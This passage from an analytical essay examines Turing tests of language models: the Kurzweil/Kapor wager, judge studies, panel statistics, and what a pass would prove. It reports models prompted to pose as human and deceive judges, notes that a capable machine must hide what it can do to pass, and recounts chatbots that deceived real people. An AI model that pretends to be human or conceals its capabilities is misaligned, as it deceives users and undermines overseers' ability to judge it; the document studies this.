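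The writer who wanted puzzles suggested saying, as a compromise, that language models can pass a restricted, weak version of the test but not an unrestricted, adversarial one. The first half sensibly describes Jones and Bergen's results. Nobody knows whether the second half is true, because nobody has given a language model the unrestricted test.

### Whether anyone has run such a test

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the result of a test that meets the wager's rules or all three of the Metaculus conditions. Researchers have mostly made their tests broader or more numerous instead of longer. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, or about 38 per judge, covering six tasks that included conversation, captioning pictures and naming colours. The results are good evidence of which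 human abilities machines can imitate, but weak evidence of whether a machine could pass as human through two hours of questioning by a hostile expert.

Using AI systems as judges would make long tests much cheaper, but the systems may judge poorly. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a study in which seven chatbots tried to tell humans from AIs. Across 98 tests, they identified only three AI participants.

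Long tests with expert judges can take less human labour than short tests with many participants. One trial under the wager's rules takes 24 hours of the judges' time and 18 hours of the foils', so three trials would take 126 hours. Jones and Bergen's study of 15-minute games took 198 hours, with two people in each of its 396 games. Experts willing to give up a whole day are harder to find than online workers willing to chat for 15 minutes, but a university or an AI company could recruit them.

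A likelier explanation is that nobody has needed to hold a session early. Under the wager's rules, Kurzweil, the other committee members or the Long Now Foundation may call for a session at any time before the final one in 2029. A committee member who calls one must find the money for it, and the foundation need not hold more than two early sessions. Kurzweil wins the bet if a machine passes once before the end of 2029, so he could gain from trying early, but he loses nothing by waiting for better machines.

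The bet was still open in April 2026, when its Long Bets entry showed no winner. In September, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that Kurzweil stood by his forecast for 2029.

### What forecasters expect

In October 2025, the 525 forecasters on another Metaculus question, Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020), together gave an 85 per cent chance that a computer would pass before 2030. Metaculus's median forecast for a pass on the long, informed, adversarial test was then 10 May 2029, with a one-in-four chance of a pass by 9 November 2026, a date that has now gone by. These forecasts are more than a year old and may be out of date.

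A newer forecast is less favourable to Kurzweil. In June 2026, Daniel Reeves's market on the prediction site Manifold, which had 985 traders, gave a 54 per cent chance that an AI would pass the wager's version of the test by the end of 2029.

Such a number depends on more than whether a machine will be good enough. A smaller market, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, pays out on Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won. For him to win through a test, someone must supply a machine that will pose as human, the session must take place, and the committee must decide how many trials count as a pass. Kurzweil could lose the bet at any of these points even if a capable machine exists.

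On Manifold's *AGI When?*, one trader argued that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules. That seems too confident, because Jones and Bergen needed only a prompt to get ordinary commercial models to pose as human for 15 minutes, although staying in character through six hours of hostile questions may well take more. The same trader pointed out that either Kurzweil or Kapor could concede. Kapor might do so if he came to believe that machines were clever enough to pass, even if their makers had trained them not to pose as human.

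## What more time, more expertise and more judges each add

Researchers have separately varied the length of the test, the judges' knowledge and the number of judges, but nobody has published a two-hour test with expert judges. The results so far suggest that a judge who doesn't know what to ask gains little from extra time, and that adding judges makes a verdict more reliable without making the test harder.

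### Five minutes and fifteen

Among Jones and Bergen's online workers, the fooling rate of LLaMa-3.1 with a persona prompt fell from 65 per cent at five minutes to 56 per cent at fifteen, and ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17 per cent. If the extra time made no difference, chance would produce either change on its own about one time in ten, but a combined change this large only about one time in fifty.

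The results of the two studies probably differ for a real reason, but that reason may not be the extra time. Jones and Bergen ran the longer study later, with different people, who may have known more about chatbots. Those judges also had to stay for the full fifteen minutes, while judges in the shorter study could give a verdict as soon as they had decided. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to randomly assign judges from one pool to five minutes, fifteen minutes or two hours with the same machine.

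Comparing short and long games within the five-minute studies doesn't reliably show what more time adds. Judges who spent longer with LLaMa were right more often, but those who spent longer with ELIZA were right less often. Judges who saw through ELIZA probably ended the game early, so the long games were the ones in which the judge was still unsure. This is more likely than extra time making ELIZA more convincing.

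### Two studies in which judges caught the machine

Older models did much worse in two other three-party tests. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) set no time limit. The researchers recruited people at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, excluding anyone from computer science or philosophy. Each judge used two laptops, one connected to a person in another room and one to GPT-4-Turbo, and labelled each "COMPUTER" or "HUMAN" when ready to decide. The judges were right in 36 of 37 games, which lasted about 14 minutes on average.

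The same researchers ran 37 games in which a man imitated a woman, and judges got only 16 right. GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed badly by Turing's original comparison. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their conclusion differed from that of the five-minute studies because they didn't limit the time.

Their own data don't support this explanation. Game length didn't significantly predict whether the judge was right, although judges made only one mistake in the games against the machine, so an effect would have been very hard to detect. A bigger problem is that LLaMa and GPT-5 later did well against judges who had fifteen minutes, about as long as the average game at Canterbury.

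The machine's instructions are a more likely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to write formally, in no more than two sentences, and to make frequent grammatical mistakes. They also told it to pause before answering, which a language model can't do by itself because it only produces text. If the chat software didn't add the pause, some replies may have come too fast for a human typist. Jones and Bergen, in their persona prompt, told the model to use slang. The model mattered too. Jones and Bergen's judges caught GPT-4o, which had no persona, in 78 per cent of five-minute games.

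The Canterbury study shows that judges want more than five minutes when they can choose. Only 4 of its 74 games, including those between men and women, ended that quickly. Temtsin and colleagues estimate that a limit of 44 minutes would be almost as good as none, and recommend 24 to 34 minutes as a practical compromise.

Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, criticises the other study for drawing its conclusion from limited data. In that experiment, nine out of ten judges identified ChatGPT-4 after seven-minute chats, and said they could tell because its answers were more intelligent than the person's. If all ten had been guessing, at least nine would have been right only about 1 per cent of the time, so the judges could almost certainly tell the difference. But ten verdicts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent, and every game used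 the same prompt.

### Reading more and asking more

A longer conversation gives the judge more text to read and more chances to ask questions. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) tested only the effect of reading more. In the study, 203 people saw pairs of discussions, one from Reddit and one written by a language model, and identified the real one 61 per cent of the time. Length had no significant effect overall, though the researchers had expected longer discussions to be easier to judge. Accuracy peaked at eight comments and fell to about chance at sixteen, perhaps because people stopped paying attention.

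Ordinary judges seem to gain little from asking questions, although it should help more than extra reading. Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, had students hold 616 five-minute conversations and then asked 50 others from the same student population to judge the transcripts. The live judges were right 64 per cent of the time and the readers 60 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Either the live judges didn't know which questions to ask, or the machines could handle whatever they asked.

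It matters which of these is true, because time helps only if some questions work. Suppose that each question has the same small chance of drawing out an answer no human would give. Jones and Bergen's judges sent each player about four messages in five minutes and eleven in fifteen, so at that pace they would send about 88 in two hours. The chance of exposing the machine would then be:

| Chance per question | 5 minutes (4 questions) | 15 minutes (11 questions) | 2 hours (88 questions) |
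|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 36% |
| 2% | 8% | 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 34% | 69% | nearly 100% |

If one question in fifty reveals a weakness, a judge would usually miss it in fifteen minutes but find it in two hours. GPT-5's success in fifteen minutes is therefore weak evidence that it could last for two hours. But more time doesn't help a judge whose questions never reveal a weakness, even if they ask 88 of them. Real questions also aren't independent, since a machine that can describe its imaginary school can probably describe its imaginary teachers too. The two-hour figures therefore overestimate the chance that a judge who keeps asking similar questions will find a weakness.

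### People who can spot AI-written articles

The best evidence that some people have a talent for spotting AI comes from a study of finished text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to read 300 non-fiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half to match, using the same titles and subtitles.

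Four of the first five readers seldom or never used language models for writing. They labelled 57 per cent of the AI articles and about half of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing, but they were nearly as confident as the readers who did well. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and made almost no mistakes. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience, who all did well too.

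On the first 60 articles, these five experts identified 93 per cent of the AI articles and mistook about 3 per cent of the human ones for AI. Across all 300, their majority verdict was wrong only once. The researchers gave them no training or feedback. Five is a small number, but Russell and colleagues chose the last four for their experience before seeing how they would do, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

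This skill may not carry over to live conversation. The experts relied on words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists keep writing "says" where AI tends to write "notes" or "explains". An article gives readers hundreds of words in which to spot these habits, but Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters. A model playing a bored teenager is also unlikely to use words like "testament".

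One of the five experts caught only 17 per cent of the articles written by o1-pro, a newer model, because this reader relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt made their models write informally, so an expert judge could make the same mistake in their test.

Knowing more about language models didn't help their judges. Jones and Bergen (2025) report in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an earlier version of the study, that even people who did research with such models did no better. But knowing how a language model works, or chatting with one often, isn't the same as correcting its prose for a living, so the survey may have missed the people with the relevant skill. Nobody seems to have let readers like Russell's experts question a persona-prompted model.

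### Questions that work

Expert judges would also have to unlearn some plausible ideas about what to ask. Mitchell Kapor expected questions about human experience to expose a machine, because it has no body. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute studies, such questions were among the least effective, as were questions about the weather.

The most accurate judges either said something bizarre or tried to make the machine abandon its instructions. Few judges did either. We can't be sure the tactics themselves worked, because the people who thought of them may have been better judges anyway. Researchers could test this by teaching the tactics to a random half of the judges.

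Judges were also unusually accurate when they based their verdict on how directly a player handled questions, or on something the player didn't know. Ignorance now suggests a human, whereas in the older idea of a Turing test it gave the machine away. A language model is trained on far more text than any person could read, so it has to feign ignorance to pass as human. An expert judge could ask about several obscure subjects to see whether the player knows too much about all of them.

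These tactics would probably work less well once they became popular. A developer who knew that judges were testing for excessive knowledge could tell the model to say "no idea" more often. Expertise about last year's models may therefore help judges less than it seems, which is a good reason for the Metaculus rules to require experts on contemporary AI.

### Machines as judges

Automated judges can show whether people fail to spot a machine because the conversation contains no clues or because they miss them. Hager and colleagues gave their 557 pairs of five-minute conversations to various AI systems, which had to pick the conversation in each pair that involved two humans. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was right 89 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 78 per cent and GPT-5.5 76 per cent. The people who had held the conversations were right 55 per cent of the time. Most of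 these conversations therefore contained enough evidence to identify the machine, but the human judges often missed or misread it.

The automated judges had different weaknesses:

| Judge | Machines without a persona | Machines with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Human judges | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero did about equally well against machines with and without a persona, because it detects statistical patterns in wording that remain when a model adopts a persona. But it identified ELIZA, which isn't a language model and whose replies lack those patterns, only 59 per cent of the time. The two language models identified ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues also warn that the best judges were newer than the machines they judged and may have seen writing by such machines during training. These judges might do worse against machines as new as they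 are.

Weaker models make poor judges. Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged only 49 per cent of their transcripts correctly, mainly because it called 81 per cent of all players human. On Hager's benchmark, several small or old models did no better than chance.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, measured the missed evidence more directly, using short written answers to questions about stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. A simple statistical model based on features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from people's with about 92 per cent accuracy. The figure for the older GPT-4 was 98 per cent, so the newer model's writing was closer to human writing but still easy to distinguish from it.

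Zhao and colleagues showed human judges two answers and asked them to pick the human's. On a scale where 0 means guessing, the judges scored 1.10 against GPT-4 but only 0.27 against GPT-5. When GPT-5 was the judge, it scored 2.01. Human judges did better against GPT-5, at 0.77, when asked to pick the AI's answer instead. The two tasks are logically the same, since there are only two answers, but people may look for different things. Frequent chatbot users did better than other people only when looking for the AI. Jones and Bergen asked their judges which player was human, so changing only the wording might make their test slightly harder for chatbots to pass.

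In a study with a wider range of tasks, even simple AI judges beat people. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), an early version of the six-task study by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, compared 10 AI judges with 1,126 human ones. Many of its tests involved captions, single words or colours, so the result is weaker evidence about conversation than Hager's benchmark.

Russell's experts matched the best commercial detector on articles by reading them, so people who know what to look for can see at least some of what detectors pick up. That doesn't mean an expert could learn to spot everything a detector can pick up, because nobody can estimate the probability of each word while chatting.

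### Two judges out of three

Adding judges has a different effect from adding time or expertise. Kurzweil and Kapor's wager requires the machine to convince at least two of its three judges. Call the chance that it fools any one judge *q*, and suppose that the judges err independently. It fools all three with probability *q*³. It can fool exactly two in three ways, depending on which judge gets it right, and each has probability *q*²(1 − *q*). The total is

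*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*) = 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

The same reasoning gives the figures for larger panels:

| Chance of fooling one judge | At least 2 of 3 | At least 3 of 5 | At least 6 of 11 | All 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 73% | 82% | 87% | 95% | 39% |

Under a majority rule, adding judges lowers the chance of passing for a machine that fools less than half of judges and raises it for one that fools more than half. GPT-4.5 with a persona fooled 73 per cent of Jones and Bergen's judges, so it would be more likely to pass with a panel of three such judges than with one. If those judges were too easy to fool, a panel would make the problem worse.

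Requiring the machine to fool all three judges would cut its chances to 39 per cent, but this rule is unfair to good machines because even real people don't convince everybody. In AI21's online game, players accepted real people as human 73 per cent of the time. If the wager's judges were equally suspicious, at least one of the three would mistake a real person for a machine 61 per cent of the time, and at least two would do so 18 per cent of the time.

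### When judges make the same mistake

The formula overestimates the accuracy of panels whose members think alike. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, people who read the same transcripts agreed with one another much more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of this agreement arose because most readers correctly identified ELIZA as a machine, but readers also shared mistakes. GPT-4o passed for human 84 per cent of the time when instructed to use informal language and make spelling errors, and 30 per cent when instructed only to seem human. Judges who all believe that machines can't write casually will make the same mistake.

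If three judges always gave the same verdict, the panel would be no better than one judge. If they shared a verdict in half of the trials and judged independently in the other half, a machine that fools one judge 30 per cent of the time would convince the panel 26 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent if they always judged independently. With eleven judges, the figure would be 19 per cent instead of 8, and adding more judges could not bring it below 15.

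Russell's five experts show how valuable differences between judges can be. The one who took informal writing as a sign of a human author caught 17 per cent of o1-pro's articles, and none when the model was told to make its writing seem more human. The other four each caught at least 87 per cent of both sets. The majority vote of the five therefore missed only one of the 60 AI articles. If all five had judged like the reader who missed most, it would have missed nearly all of them.

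Organisers should choose judges who use different methods, such as one who listens for stock phrases, one who tests knowledge and one who sets traps. They should also use plenty of human foils. Under the wager's rules, all the judges in a trial meet the same three foils. If one of them comes across as a machine, as Cynthia Clay did at the first Loebner contest, several judges may make the same mistake.

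### How a perfect imitator could lose the wager

If no median ranks tie, a machine that nobody could tell from a person would still fail the wager's ranking rule half the time. The rule requires the machine's median rank to equal or beat those of at least two of the three foils, which without ties means coming first or second. If judges can't tell the four candidates apart, the machine is equally likely to come first, second, third or last.

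Ties help the machine, because it only has to equal a foil's median. If each of the three judges ranks the candidates independently and at random, the machine has a 56 per cent chance of passing, based on a count of all possible rankings. If the judges tend to agree about who seems human, ties become rarer and the chance of passing falls back towards half. Each foil would fail as often as the machine under the same rule.

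The Metaculus rule is much easier to pass. With five foils, half the judges need only rate the machine above at least one foil, and a judge who ranks at random does so five times in six. With three independent judges, a perfect imitator would therefore pass about 93 per cent of the time.

### How many verdicts are enough

Three verdicts are too few to measure how reliably a machine fools judges, though they can decide a bet. A machine that fools only 30 per cent of judges has a better than one-in-five chance of fooling at least two out of three. Even a machine that fools all three might fool judges only half the time, since such a machine would get that result one time in eight.

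The number of verdicts needed depends on how small a difference the test should detect. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about 194 verdicts to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a machine that wins either 60 or 40 per cent of its games from one that wins 50 per cent. They need only about 35 if the machine wins 73 per cent, but about 780 if it wins 55 per cent. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of 150 games in the fifteen-minute study, so its borderline result isn't surprising.

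These numbers are right only if every verdict is independent. If each judge gives four verdicts, and a judge's verdicts have a correlation of, say, 0.1, the test needs about 252 verdicts instead of 194. Comparing the machine with the same few foils every time causes a similar problem, because the result then depends partly on how human those foils seem.

A strict test therefore has to trade the length of games against their number. In a fifteen-minute game, a judge and a foil spend half an hour between them per verdict, so 194 verdicts take 97 hours of people's time. With two-hour games, they take 776 hours, and the judges would have to be experts, and preferably the foils too. If money is short, it would make sense to start with perhaps 35 long games. That would be too few to show that a machine is exactly as convincing as a person, but enough to show whether experts with two hours catch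 it about three times in four.

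## What a pass would and would not prove, standard by standard

If a machine passed a well-run Turing test, people might conclude that it can deceive ordinary users, that it could replace a person in conversation, that it is intelligent, or that it understands what it says and is conscious. These conclusions need different evidence. Fooling a student for five minutes may be enough to show that a machine can deceive people, but conversation alone may never show that it is conscious.

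### Deceiving people and replacing them

A machine deceives someone each time a judge mistakes it for the human, so even a short test with ordinary judges is direct evidence that it can deceive people. But the machine only has to pass as a stranger in such a test. It might not pass as the judge's sister, because the judge would expect her to remember things they had done together.

A pass also shows only what a system can do when told to pose as human. The most successful models in Jones and Bergen's tests had instructions to play a character, so the results don't show how often the same models would claim to be human if nobody asked them to.

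Whether a machine could replace a person depends on what the conversation is for. If the purpose is a pleasant five-minute chat, passing a short test is fairly good evidence that it could. But someone who phones a nurse wants the right advice, and a Turing test doesn't score answers for correctness. People make mistakes too, so giving a wrong dose in a natural tone may even help the machine pass.

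Rapaport gives an example of a fluent mistake. He searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier, and the AI summary described an actor and comedian who was also a professor of science and technology policy. Rapaport was impressed until he learned there are two David Alan Griers. A person in a hurry could have made the same mistake, so it would hardly expose a machine. But someone who relied on the summary could easily write to the wrong man.

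An oral exam is a better model for this purpose. Turing compared the two-party version of his game to one, because an examiner can find out whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". To learn whether a chatbot could replace a nurse on the phone, researchers should use experienced nurses as both the judges and the humans the chatbot is compared with, and score its advice as well as how human it seems. Even then, a two-hour exam can't show whether the chatbot would keep a promise to call a patient back days later.

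### Block's machine

Whether a pass is evidence of intelligence depends on what intelligence is. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) compares two views. In one, intelligence is like a cold, which requires a germ as well as symptoms, so a boy who wants to stay home from school can fake it by coughing and complaining. In the other, intelligence is like fluency in Italian. Someone who has talked to you in perfect Italian for an hour can't be faking fluency, because talking like that is what fluency means.

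Gonçalves reports that the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took Turing's proposal as a definition or a strong criterion of intelligence, and never thought of running it as a practical contest. But in 1956 McCarthy and Claude Shannon pointed out that a machine with a complete set of prepared replies would satisfy the definition without thinking in any ordinary sense.

The philosopher Ned Block developed this into a full argument in 1981. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he first removes the human judge, who might be too gullible, or so perceptive that he rejects an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style. Block asks instead whether a machine must be intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything at all that someone might type. He then describes a machine that can do this for an hour:

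1. A typist can produce only a finite number of different sequences of sentences in an hour. The programmers list them all.
2. They keep the sequences that read as conversations in which one side always makes sense, perhaps by replying as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line.
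4. The judge answers. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and continues in the same way.

This machine never says anything foolish, but it only looks things up. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block concludes that sensible conversation isn't enough for intelligence, and that how a machine produces the conversation also matters.

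*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. That is hard to defend for the first hour, because the programmers have included a sensible response to everything the judge could type.

A more obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers a rough estimate in which an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, and that one conceivable counterexample can refute such a claim. This is a fair answer to someone defining intelligence, but people who hold Turing tests want evidence about machines that could exist, so the size of the list matters a lot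 to them.

### How the length of a conversation limits what a machine can look up

René Descartes similarly thought in the seventeenth century that a machine would need a separate arrangement of its organs for each situation, and so could never have enough of them for "all the contingencies of life" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Shieber shows how quickly a machine would run out of these arrangements.

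Suppose the judge makes three remarks, each chosen from the same ten. A machine that looks up its replies must store 10 replies for the first remark, 100 for the possible pairs and 1,000 for the possible sequences of three, or 1,110 in all. A fourth remark would require another 10,000, so the number of stored replies grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

The same reasoning works for ordinary English. Each character of English text carries about one bit of information, so there are roughly 2ᴸ plausible texts of *L* characters. A machine that has a stored reply for each of them needs a store of at least about 2ᴸ bits. A store of *S* bits is therefore too small once

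*L* > log₂ *S*.

Shieber applies this to the largest store he can imagine, the whole universe. He allows one bit for every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the smallest scale at which information can physically be stored, which gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect us has a volume of less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it can hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits. Shieber rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe, and the formula gives a length of about 670 characters. The first row below adds a large language model for comparison.

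| Store | Capacity in bits | Length at which it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| A language model made of a trillion 16-bit numbers | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 44 characters |
| The universe, by a stricter physical limit | 10¹²⁰ | about 400 characters |
| The universe, by Shieber's generous estimate | 10²⁰⁰ | about 670 characters |
| A store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger still | 10¹²⁰⁰ | about 4,000 characters |

Saying 670 characters, or about 140 words, takes less than a minute. Even if Shieber's estimate of the universe's information capacity were too small by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, 800 words would be enough.

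Typed conversation is slower than speech. If a judge's messages average 40 characters (an invented figure), the four that Jones and Bergen's judges typically sent in five minutes come to 160 characters. Block's machine, which looks up its replies, would need about 10⁴⁸ bits of storage for a test of that length. That is far more than any computer has, but within the storage capacity Shieber assumes for the universe. At the same pace, a judge would type about 3,800 characters in two hours. A five-minute test therefore rules out Block's machine in practice, and a two-hour test also rules it out under Shieber's physical assumptions.

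A machine could still pass by having stored replies to only the questions that happened to come up. Shieber deals with this by treating the test as a random sample of conversations. A machine that responds sensibly in 75 out of 100 randomly chosen conversations can probably do so in more than half of all possible conversations. By Shieber's formula, a machine that can't would score 75 or higher in fewer than about one in 500 such tests.

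But real judges don't choose their questions at random. Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk, so a machine that was good only at small talk would have found their questions unusually easy. Demonstrations by a machine's makers are even weaker evidence, because the makers can stick to topics it handles well. Shieber points out that a successful test therefore convinces only the judge who conducted it. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards can't tell whether the judge chose the questions freely.

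Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails against any machine that could physically exist, not that he has proved a pass is enough for intelligence. A builder might still combine a smaller store with tricks like ELIZA's. Block suggests this himself, and adds that such a machine would only have to do as well as most people, many of whom would ramble, lose interest or complain about the test. It is less plausible that the machine could pass after hours of hard questions, but Shieber's calculation doesn't rule it out.

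The calculation shows that language models are not Block's machine. A model that could only look up whole conversations would run out of replies after about nine words, so language models must work out most of their replies in some other way. Some people think that this way of working rules out intelligence too. In Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, the Cambridge professor Sarah Dillon calls the test irrelevant because language models are "just sequence prediction machines". Rapaport has a good answer. Asked what he is doing while writing an essay, he could truthfully say that he is firing neurons, but he is also writing an essay. Dillon needs to explain why predicting words involves no intelligence, as Block did for looking up replies.

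### Questions that only a human life could answer

Robert French thinks a pass would prove intelligence, but that the test is far too hard for anything except a human being. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Its two philosophers can't agree on what flying is, so they decide to certify that a machine can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters and bats would fail this test, even though both fly.

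French argues that a Turing test would reject intelligent machines in the same way, because a judge can ask about associations that people pick up over a lifetime without noticing. Before the test, the judge asks a sample of people to rate, from 0 to 10, how good "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star, or how good dry leaves are as hiding places. The judge then puts 50 to 100 such questions to both players and picks as human the one whose ratings are closer to the sample's average. The judge could also measure how much faster each player recognises "butter" as a word after seeing "bread".

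French thinks that even a person with eyes on their knees would fail the test, because they would have different associations with long trousers and crowded hallways. Nobody believes that intelligence depends on where a person's eyes are. Banning questions that test for these associations wouldn't help either, since any question about jokes, poems or analogies draws on the same associations.

An early test with a computer program supported him. French and Labiouse, in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, examined a program that estimated such ratings from how often words occurred together. People thought lawyers were most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks, but the program's estimates put them closest to computers, cats and telephones.

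That is weak evidence about current language models, which learn much more from text than which words occur together and were presumably trained on many jokes about lawyers and sharks. Questions about human experience, such as what warmth feels like, seldom exposed the machine in Jones and Bergen's tests, but their judges lacked the sample of human answers that French's method requires for comparison.

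French's method may also favor a machine over a human foil with unusual tastes. A model trained on the writing of millions of people could come closer to the average rating than any single person does, so the judge would pick the model as the human.

French (2000) repeated in *Peeking behind the screen* that no computer could pass a rigorous test without having experienced the world as humans do. A language model that did well in his rating games would refute this prediction, but not his point about the seagulls, which requires only that something can be intelligent without being much like us.

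### Intelligent machines that would fail

That point matters more now that machines can do things no human foil could. By late 2026 AI systems had proved several mathematical conjectures open for decades. METR, a group that evaluates AI, reported in November that the best public models succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. A player who finished such a task during a Turing test would lose at once. To pass, a very capable machine has to hide much of what it can do, as the player in Turing's example does by getting a sum wrong.

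A machine could fail before a panel of experts because it can't follow a complicated story, because it knows more than one person plausibly would about both Finnish tax law and Byzantine coins, or because its makers trained it to admit that it is an AI. Only the first reason counts against its intelligence, so organisers should publish the judges' reasons as well as their verdicts.

Rapaport instead lists 18 things an AI system should be able to do before a demanding judge calls it intelligent. They include making and carrying out plans, acting without a prompt, remembering what it has learned and caring about the truth. In January 2026 he was confident that language models lacked many of these abilities, though he conceded in a note that the models improve almost daily and that parts of the list might be out of date. The planning item does seem out of date, since a system can hardly finish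 a day's programming without making a plan and noticing when it goes wrong. It is much less clear whether any model cares about the truth.

Some items on the list concern things a judge can't observe. Rapaport objects, for example, that language models draw inferences without a "reasoning module". But earlier in the same essay he argues that the judge should go by a system's output, however the system produces it. By that standard, a machine that reliably draws the right inferences meets the requirement even without such a module.

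### Understanding and consciousness

"Understanding" can mean an ability or an experience. If understanding a poem means being able to explain it, compare it with others and answer objections, a long test with expert judges can give good evidence of it. In one of Turing's examples, the judge asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a Shakespeare sonnet, and the player replies that it wouldn't scan. A player who could keep answering this well for two hours would understand the sonnet, at least in the sense of having an ability.

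The judge would still not know whether the player's explanations described what had gone on inside it. Rapaport describes how the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation about the mathematician Vera T. Sós. ChatGPT answered that Vera is a woman's name. That is a good reason, but ChatGPT may have come up with it afterwards and not used it when translating. People can do this too. Some patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated give confident but false explanations of their own behaviour. So a plausible explanation is evidence that a player can reason about a subject, but much weaker evidence of how it reached its answer.

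The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that fluent answers don't require understanding. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols, and people outside receive perfectly good replies in Chinese. Searle concluded that following such rules isn't understanding, but others think the whole room understands even though the man doesn't. A harder Turing test can't settle this, because both sides already assume the room would pass.

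Passing a Turing test would not show whether a machine is conscious, since even a person can describe a pain without having one. A language model has learned from many human descriptions of pain, warmth and grief, so we should expect it to describe them convincingly whether or not it feels anything. Two more hours of the same kind of conversation would add very little evidence. To find out whether it is conscious, researchers would need a theory of which processes produce consciousness and some way to look for them inside the machine.

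### Rapaport's two kinds of judge

Rapaport distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly chat, from incredulous ones, who probe for what is missing. He uses this distinction to explain why people disagree about whether AI has passed. He thinks the general public has accepted language models while most of the demanding judges haven't, and that people should err on the side of incredulity. He wants judges to be experts on intelligence, not necessarily on computers, so he sees no conflict with Turing's wish for a jury that isn't expert about machines.

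Rapaport argues that passing a Turing test is irrelevant to the social and moral problems of trusting chatbots, because we should think critically about what we read, whoever or whatever wrote it. He compares chatbots to Wikipedia, which people distrusted at first because anybody could edit it. They came to trust it as knowledgeable readers found its articles generally sound, and the same could happen with chatbots if their output improves.

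He is right about false beliefs about the world. A wrong dose is equally dangerous whether or not the chatbot that gives it can pass a Turing test. But checking the output for accuracy doesn't protect people from identity deception. Everything "Ivana" told Robert Epstein about Russia could have been accurate, and she would still have been a chatbot rather than a woman who wanted to meet him. Someone about to send money to a person they met online needs to know whether that person exists.

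Rapaport's claim is hard to reconcile with his own account of the danger, which is that people are willing to trust systems that would fail a test with an incredulous judge. If that were the problem, passing the stricter test would make a system safer to trust. But a system that could mislead experts for hours might be more dangerous than one they could expose, unless it were also honest.

Test results are relevant to harm, but the right test depends on the question. A test of how capable a machine is should use the judges who are hardest to fool, since success with an easy judge may be due more to the judge than to the machine's abilities. To find out how much harm the machine could do, researchers should study people who have had no warning, especially the most vulnerable, because they are the most likely to get hurt. A machine that fails to fool the hardest judges may still fool these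 people.

For the same reason, a chatbot's failure before a panel of experts is no evidence that it is safe. ELIZA would fail at once, yet it deceived some of Joseph Weizenbaum's subjects. Meta's chatbot Billie would probably have done badly in a two-hour interview with AI researchers too, but it still deceived Thongbue Wongbandue.

Running a proper test on unwarned people is difficult because asking for their consent usually warns them. Researchers can hide the purpose of a study and explain it afterwards, as they did in the experiment where people texted a language model for a week. Doing this to someone with dementia would be much harder to justify. A company could avoid deceiving anybody new by searching its records for users who try to meet a chatbot or ask for its address. Some of them will only be playing along, so the count would be rough, but it would describe the product's actual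 users.

### "The next Turing tests"
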